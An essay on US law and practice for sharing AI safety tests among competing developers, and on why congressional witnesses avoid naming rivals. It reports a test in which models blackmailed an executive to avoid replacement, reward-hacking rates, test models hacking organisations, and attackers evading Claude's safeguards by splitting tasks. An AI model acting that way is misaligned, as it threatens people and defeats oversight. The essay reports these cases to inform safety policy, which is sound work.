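From 2000 until 2024, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* explained how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department judged joint projects. The guidelines set out safety zones, within which the agencies would generally not challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and another covered research projects if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work.

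The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors on 11 December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI. The agencies also said the guidelines "risk creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), and told companies to consult the statutes and case law. The FTC voted 3–2 for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it and now chairs the FTC, later complained that it had left businesses "in the dark".

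In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into whether to write new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They asked companies and trade associations whether guidance would be useful and what it should cover, according to the law-firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The comment period closed in May, but the agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December. The Justice Department published a memo about AI on 3 December, but according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026), it covers how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls and gives no advice on working with competitors.

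The loss of the old guidelines has a limited effect on the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together probably hold far more than 20% of the market, so they could have relied only on the research zone. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed to the agencies a new 25% threshold for research collaborations, but this would probably exclude the three companies too. Several narrower protections may still apply.

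The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew the guidelines but kept their 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, in which they explain that properly designed exchanges of technical warnings are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption doesn't cover discussions of prices or "future competitive planning", which would probably include launch dates.

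The 2015 law could cover some safeguard tests, because a jailbreak that gets a model to attack computer systems might qualify as a method of defeating a security control. The law would be hard to apply to a virology test or a test of whether a model deceives its developer. Companies also can't rely on the law being in force, because Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. Its status in December 2026 is unclear.

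The National Cooperative Research and Production Act best suits companies that want to build a test together. It covers joint experiments, testing, and the exchange of research findings, and it requires courts to judge this work under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, rather than three times that amount, for conduct the companies disclosed.

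This law could cover all three kinds of safety test if the companies' joint work is real research. It would not cover an agreement to restrict sales, or an exchange of commercial information that the research did not need. The Act also limits damages against standards organisations that use open and balanced procedures, but this protection does not cover the companies that take part. SAFA might therefore have more protection than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would for their part in its decisions.

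A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter on whether the department would challenge it. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for power companies to exchange cybersecurity information, and the 2014 policy statement drew on that letter. A group of AI developers could request a letter for a shared test, including its rules for handling results on unreleased models.

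Such a letter states only the department's current intentions. The FTC, state authorities and private plaintiffs could still sue, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. The department also publishes requests and replies, which may deter companies that want to keep their plans private. But a letter could address safety testing far more precisely than general guidance, and the companies could apply without waiting for Congress.

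### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Lehane compared this work to safety cooperation among airlines.

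Amodei and Lehane were partly talking about different things, since Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together and Lehane was describing work on safety. Developers can exchange a jailbreak or a grading method without a waiver, but a joint delay carries more legal risk under any ordinary reading of the law.

The Frontier Model Forum's position is closer to Lehane's. In June, Meserole asked Congress for guidance rather than an exemption, and said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. Legal uncertainty had not stopped the Forum's members from sharing, but it may make them cautious about sharing results, which is legally riskier than sharing jailbreaks.

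Most experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law that technology has made outdated. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

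Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, but that any AI legislation was unlikely to pass by the end of the year. The exemption would mainly protect companies from private lawsuits, which agency guidance cannot prevent. As Claims Journal describes it, the proposal covers information sharing, so it would not permit a joint delay.

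### What the antitrust agencies have said

In April 2026, months before Amodei's essay, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told an audience in Washington that his team discussed information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day". Asked about the agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to share information on Chinese copying, he declined to assess it but said such work was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He also said he was open to new approaches.

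By September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was in charge of the division. He said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover threats from AI. He also said anyone from a frontier developer who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting", but nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported instead that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have done so after Woodward spoke, or may have approached other officials.

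FTC chairman Ferguson was less welcoming, saying that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He suspected them of trying to protect themselves from new competitors, but he was giving a personal opinion about exemptions and did not accuse anyone of sharing tests illegally. The FTC's separate investigation of safety incidents at AI companies does not show that the agency objects to their cooperation.

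Former officials from the Biden administration largely agree that the companies need no exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Officials from both administrations have left room for safety work, so a federal case against a carefully limited exchange of tests seems unlikely. But their public remarks do not bind their successors, and the division's leadership has been changing quickly. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to run it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

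### Export controls

Sending a test to a competitor can also break export law, even if both companies are American. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of certain technology, and giving that technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and have offices abroad, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

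Whether a test is subject to these controls depends on its contents. Questions already available online usually raise no problem, because the regulations generally exclude published information. An unpublished marking scheme that explains how to produce a dangerous pathogen might count as controlled technology, as might some code for breaking into computers. The rules make allowances for reporting a software vulnerability to people who can fix it, but it is less clear how they would treat a collection of jailbreaks that a rival wants for its own tests.

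This uncertainty affects capability and safeguard tests more than alignment tests, which rarely need hazardous technical details. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by removing hazardous details, limiting who sees the material, or asking the Commerce Department how it classifies a particular test.

### Secrecy agreements and public records

A developer usually protects its tests as trade secrets, and it can lose that protection if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them secret. Before sending a test to a competitor, it will therefore want a non-disclosure agreement covering who may see the material, what they may do with it and when they must delete it. But such an agreement can also keep a useful warning from spreading. If Anthropic's agreement with a test supplier forbids it to describe the supplier's scenarios, for instance, Anthropic may need permission before warning Google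 that one of them is faulty. Anthropic and the supplier could avoid this by including an exception for urgent safety warnings.

Material that a developer gives to a federal agency such as CAISI may also become public. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, though an exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies can probably use this exemption if they normally keep the information private and the agency has promised to do the same. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when voluntarily shared information might become public. Until Congress does, a developer may prefer to brief officials orally or send a summary instead of the test itself, which makes it harder for officials to check the result.

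A confidentiality agreement between companies cannot guarantee that their messages stay private in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs can demand relevant documents, although a judge may restrict who sees them. Developers that expect to defend their cooperation in court therefore have a reason to keep a clear record of what they shared and why. That record would also show whether a discussion about tests had turned to release dates.

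## Why witnesses avoid naming companies in public testimony

A congressional hearing is one of the few places where someone can publicly ask a developer how its safety testing compares with its rivals'. At four such hearings between September 2024 and June 2026, witnesses often described their own company's problems in detail but referred to "the industry" or "every major lab" when other developers had the same problems. Outright refusals to name a competitor are hard to find, mainly because legislators rarely pressed for a name.

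### From "our model" to "every lab"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the clearest example in June 2025, when he told a House committee about a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it sometimes tried to blackmail him. Clark added, without naming the other labs, that "models from every major AI lab exhibit similar behaviors when tested" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

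He could have named the companies without revealing anything new, because Anthropic had published a study of this behaviour a few days earlier and named the models. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so 80%. Citing these figures would have embarrassed three competitors, but also shown that none of them did worse than Claude.

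Clark was much more direct about DeepSeek. He said the Chinese company's models posed the same risks of misuse as American ones but lacked the safeguards, and that DeepSeek tested for little besides agreement with Communist Party doctrine. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had just shown the committee posters of Claude refusing to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and DeepSeek agreeing to write one. A single prompt is a very weak test, but it let the committee compare two named developers.

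Clark's caution also annoyed thezvi, who complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark had passed up several chances to tell legislators important things, mostly about how dangerous advanced AI might become rather than about rivals' names.

In December 2025 Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, testified to two House Homeland Security subcommittees that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. The attackers hid where their requests came from, split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and passed the work off as legitimate security work. Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* records him saying that the threat "is not unique to Claude and affects all AI models".

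Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, then asked how companies could share information in practice when so much of it was proprietary. Graham replied that it was very important for the industry to share what it had, internally and with the government, and Ogles moved on. In that answer Graham named no other company, although a Google vice-president was on the same panel. He did not mention the FMF's information-sharing agreement, which Anthropic had signed nine months earlier.

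At the next hearing, in June 2026, no member asked how competing developers test their models. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, said criminals had used AI to write an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. She said they did so without access to "the models that we've been talking about", according to *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). She evidently meant Anthropic's Mythos among others, but did not name it or say whose model the criminals had used. Google may not have known, but her testimony did not tell legislators which developer to ask about its safeguards.

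Legislators also speak in general terms. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner praised Anthropic for warning the government before releasing Mythos. He then asked what would stop a developer from selling such a model to the highest bidder, but said "I don't want to call out Anthropic here". At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal accused all the technology companies of doing as little as they could on safety and added that "we're not singling out one or another". Hendrix (2024) published the full exchange in *Transcript*.

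### When witnesses do name companies

Witnesses readily name companies when they are not judging them. In her *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, published by her Georgetown University research centre, CSET, Helen Toner listed models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta to explain what "frontier AI" meant.

Witnesses also name models that do well. In his written testimony of June 2026, Meserole, the FMF's executive director, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking ability, and that a version of GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network built by UK AISI. On misuse, the main text of his statement referred only to "advanced agents" and "general-purpose models". One of his examples was "vibe hacking", in which unskilled criminals let an AI model do most of the work. Anthropic had already disclosed that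 criminals were using Claude this way. Meserole's argument did not depend on whose model it was, but a legislator who read only the main text would have learned which companies' models were best at hacking but not which ones hackers had used.

Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, named Mythos in a less flattering context. He told the June 2026 hearing that software makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed with Mythos's help. But he was mostly complaining about how slowly people repair software, and he does not compete with Anthropic to build frontier models.

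The most specific criticism of named companies came at the 2024 Senate hearing, where all four witnesses had left technology companies or their boards. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have stolen GPT-4. David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta, cited reports that Elon Musk had dismissed 81% of Twitter's staff, and said TikTok was the only company he had seen improve its safety work.

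Harris also criticised Hugging Face for continuing to host versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data had included child sexual abuse images. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, who was on the panel in a personal capacity, said she hadn't known about this and wanted to follow it up. Because Harris had named the company, someone who worked there could check his claim and perhaps act on it.

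### Why they might leave names out

Witnesses have given a few of the reasons for their caution. Companies have given others when discussing similar problems elsewhere, and the rest are inferences from the witnesses' circumstances.

| Possible reason | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Stated by a witness | Toner, about OpenAI's board |
| Non-disparagement terms | Stated by a witness | Saunders, about leaving OpenAI |
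| A problem common to all developers | Stated by witnesses | Saunders, Clark and Graham |
| Named companies may stop sharing | Stated in a comparable setting | The FMF, about its private exchange |
| Results are not comparable | Stated in a comparable setting | OpenAI and Anthropic, about their 2025 joint tests |
| A trade body's duty to its members | Inferred | The FMF's funding |
| Lawsuits or a coming share sale | Inferred | The companies' legal position |
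| Not knowing how rivals test | Inferred | Developers keep many tests private |
| Reluctance to attack an American rival | Inferred | Clark's willingness to criticise DeepSeek |

Toner told senators she would say what she could about OpenAI's safety processes "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". Current executives may have similar obligations to competitors. When Clark testified, OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing each other's models and would not publish the results for another two months. This could explain why he didn't mention those tests, but not why he left out names that Anthropic had already published.

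Saunders described a harsher restriction, an agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign would lose their shares. OpenAI had released most former employees from these terms by the time he testified. Mitchell said that an employee who considers speaking out still has nobody to ask whether doing so would break a secrecy agreement, and may have to face the company's lawyers alone. Toner added that existing whistleblower laws may not help, because many worrying practices in AI are not illegal. These pressures may explain why few insiders testify, but they don't explain why an Anthropic executive would avoid naming OpenAI.

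Witnesses sometimes say "the industry" because it is accurate. Saunders said the pressure to release models quickly affected every developer, and singling out OpenAI would have suggested that its rivals were immune. Clark and Graham also had a reason to keep legislators from concluding that only Claude was dangerous, since Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures than most developers. But a problem common to all developers can still be much worse at one of them, and a statement that every model sometimes resorts to blackmail leaves out how often each one does.

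The FMF's worry about discouraging disclosure applies to testimony too. If Meserole repeated to Congress what one member had told the others in confidence, members would probably stop sharing such information with each other. The worry does not apply to results a member has already published, and Meserole was willing to quote those when they were about ability.

The FMF's member companies pay for its work, so if Meserole, its executive director, told Congress which of them had the weakest tests, he might lose that member's cooperation or even his job. He has not said that this affects his testimony. He may also know less than legislators assume. He said antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter adversarial distillation, so he could not have compared their plans on that subject at least.

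Fear of a defamation suit is probably a minor reason. American law generally protects witnesses from such suits over relevant testimony, although it would not protect an executive who later repeated the accusation to reporters. Testimony can still be useful evidence in other lawsuits, such as the one over the alleged slowdown. A company planning to sell shares to the public also has to be careful about what it says in the months before the sale, and its lawyers may advise against any remark about a competitor. None of the witnesses mentioned these concerns.

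Some witnesses may not know how other companies test their models. An Anthropic executive can describe Anthropic's tests in detail but knows little about Google's beyond what Google publishes. Witnesses at three of the four hearings were also under oath, which made a wrong claim about a rival riskier. For an unsure witness, a remark about the whole industry is safer than a specific claim and sounds more helpful than "I don't know".

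But ignorance, confidentiality and incomparable results cannot fully explain Clark's testimony. Anthropic presumably knew less about DeepSeek's internal testing than about OpenAI's, and its own results were no easier to compare with DeepSeek's, yet Clark criticised DeepSeek freely. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic needs the cooperation of other American developers but not DeepSeek's. The hearing was also about competition with China, so the committee welcomed criticism of a Chinese company. Criticising OpenAI might have looked like an attempt to win customers.

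### What legislators lose without names

A legislative committee can summon a company's chief executive or demand its documents only if it knows which company to ask. In August 2026 several members of Congress asked for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Their letter, *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their test models had hacked other organisations.

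The letter could name OpenAI and Anthropic because both had disclosed their incidents, while Google did not publicly confirm its own model's break-ins until September. The two companies therefore faced public criticism that Google avoided in the meantime. Naming only the companies that disclose incidents teaches the others to keep quiet. Naming works better when every developer has to disclose the same kinds of incident.

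Graham had a similar experience at the December 2025 hearing. Magaziner reasonably pressed him on why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the spying campaign, then asked the whole panel what regulation was needed. He did not ask Google's witness in that exchange how quickly Google would have caught the same attackers, so the committee could not tell whether two weeks was slow.

Harris told senators a story that he said circulated in at least two of the biggest technology companies, which he did not name. In the story, a bear is chasing a group of people and will eat the slowest. The bear stands for regulators and the people for companies, so a company needs to spend only enough on safety to stay ahead of one other. But if regulators can't see which company is last, even that company is safe from them and has little reason to improve. Once they can see, the last company has to improve,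 and then so does whichever company it overtakes. Companies near the front would feel little of this pressure, so naming companies would probably raise the worst standards more than the best.

Some evidence suggests that companies act when they might be named publicly. Stanford researchers reported the problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in December 2023, but according to Harris, for months nobody made a serious effort to remove the model. Shortly before he published an article about it, he contacted the companies involved, and one of them, Runway, took down its copy. Harris admitted that this might have been a coincidence, and dozens of other copies stayed online.

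### Anonymous and named test results

Organisations that test models also have to decide whether to name companies when they publish. In May 2024 UK AISI reported results for five models from major developers and identified them only by colour. It found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, that several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and that they could solve simple hacking exercises but not harder ones. The results were enough to warn governments that safeguards were weak in all five models. But without names, they could not help a hospital choose a model, and a legislator could not ask the developer with the worst results what it planned to do.

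Gray Swan, an American AI security company, names the models in its published results. Rates of reward hacking, or cheating on the task, ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% in its tracker in late 2026.

When results vary this widely, withholding the names would mislead buyers about almost every model. Suppose that four out of five models cheat 0.8% of the time and the fifth cheats 62.8% of the time. Without names, a buyer can only assume the average, 13.2%, for each model. That is more than 16 times the true rate for the four good models and about a fifth of the true rate for the worst one, so anonymity helps the worst model's developer and hurts the others.

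The four developers could respond by announcing which results are theirs, and everybody would soon work out who had the fifth, even without a published list. For this to work, the tester would have to confirm each claim, and its agreements with the developers would have to allow that. A developer that expects to do badly on the next test may also prefer that nobody start identifying their results.

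Named results need more care than anonymous ones because a mistake harms a particular company. Having one tester run the same tasks on every model avoids many of the problems that made the OpenAI and Anthropic results hard to compare, but the tester's software may still suit some models better than others. A reward-hacking rate also depends on how many tasks allow cheating and what the tester counts as cheating. The tester should therefore let each developer check its own models' transcripts before publication, and should publish enough of the method for others to dispute the result.

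The tester's connections also matter more when companies are named. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A rival of OpenAI that scored badly in Gray Swan's tests would bring this up, even though it does not make the figures wrong. UK AISI has no such commercial tie, but it depends on developers for access before release, which may be why it left out the names in 2024.

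### Telling an authority, or waiting

A tester can name the company privately to somebody who can act on the result, rather than keeping it anonymous or publishing immediately. At the 2024 hearing Toner said she expected much government testing to happen behind closed doors, which she thought was reasonable, and wanted Congress to keep in close touch with the testers. Mitchell suggested that government staff could sign secrecy agreements and examine models inside the companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, went further in June 2025 and asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in weapons. A year later President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

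Under any of these arrangements, officials would know which model had failed, but voters and customers would not. Congress would benefit only if officials passed on the names. Legislators could ask for the names in closed briefings or send witnesses written questions, as the rules of the June 2026 hearing allowed. Witnesses could more easily answer a question such as "Which of your competitors' published tests do you consider inadequate, and why?" in writing, after checking the facts, than in a five-minute exchange on camera.

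The other possibility is to publish the name later. American banks that are short of cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve, but many are reluctant because customers who found out might think the bank was failing and withdraw their money. Since 2010 the law has required the Federal Reserve to publish these borrowers' names after about two years. By then the news is unlikely to start a panic, but the public can still see whom the Federal Reserve helped.

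Two years would be too long for AI, since developers often replace their models within months. The software industry's timetable, which Google helped set, is more suitable. Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in products from Google and other companies, and gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began announcing the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details.

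UK AISI or CAISI could treat a serious jailbreak the same way, naming the developer within a week but describing the attack only after the developer has had time to block it. A tendency to deceive is harder to handle because the developer may not be able to correct it in 90 days. But describing the behaviour would help attackers much less than a working jailbreak would, so the tester would have less reason to wait.
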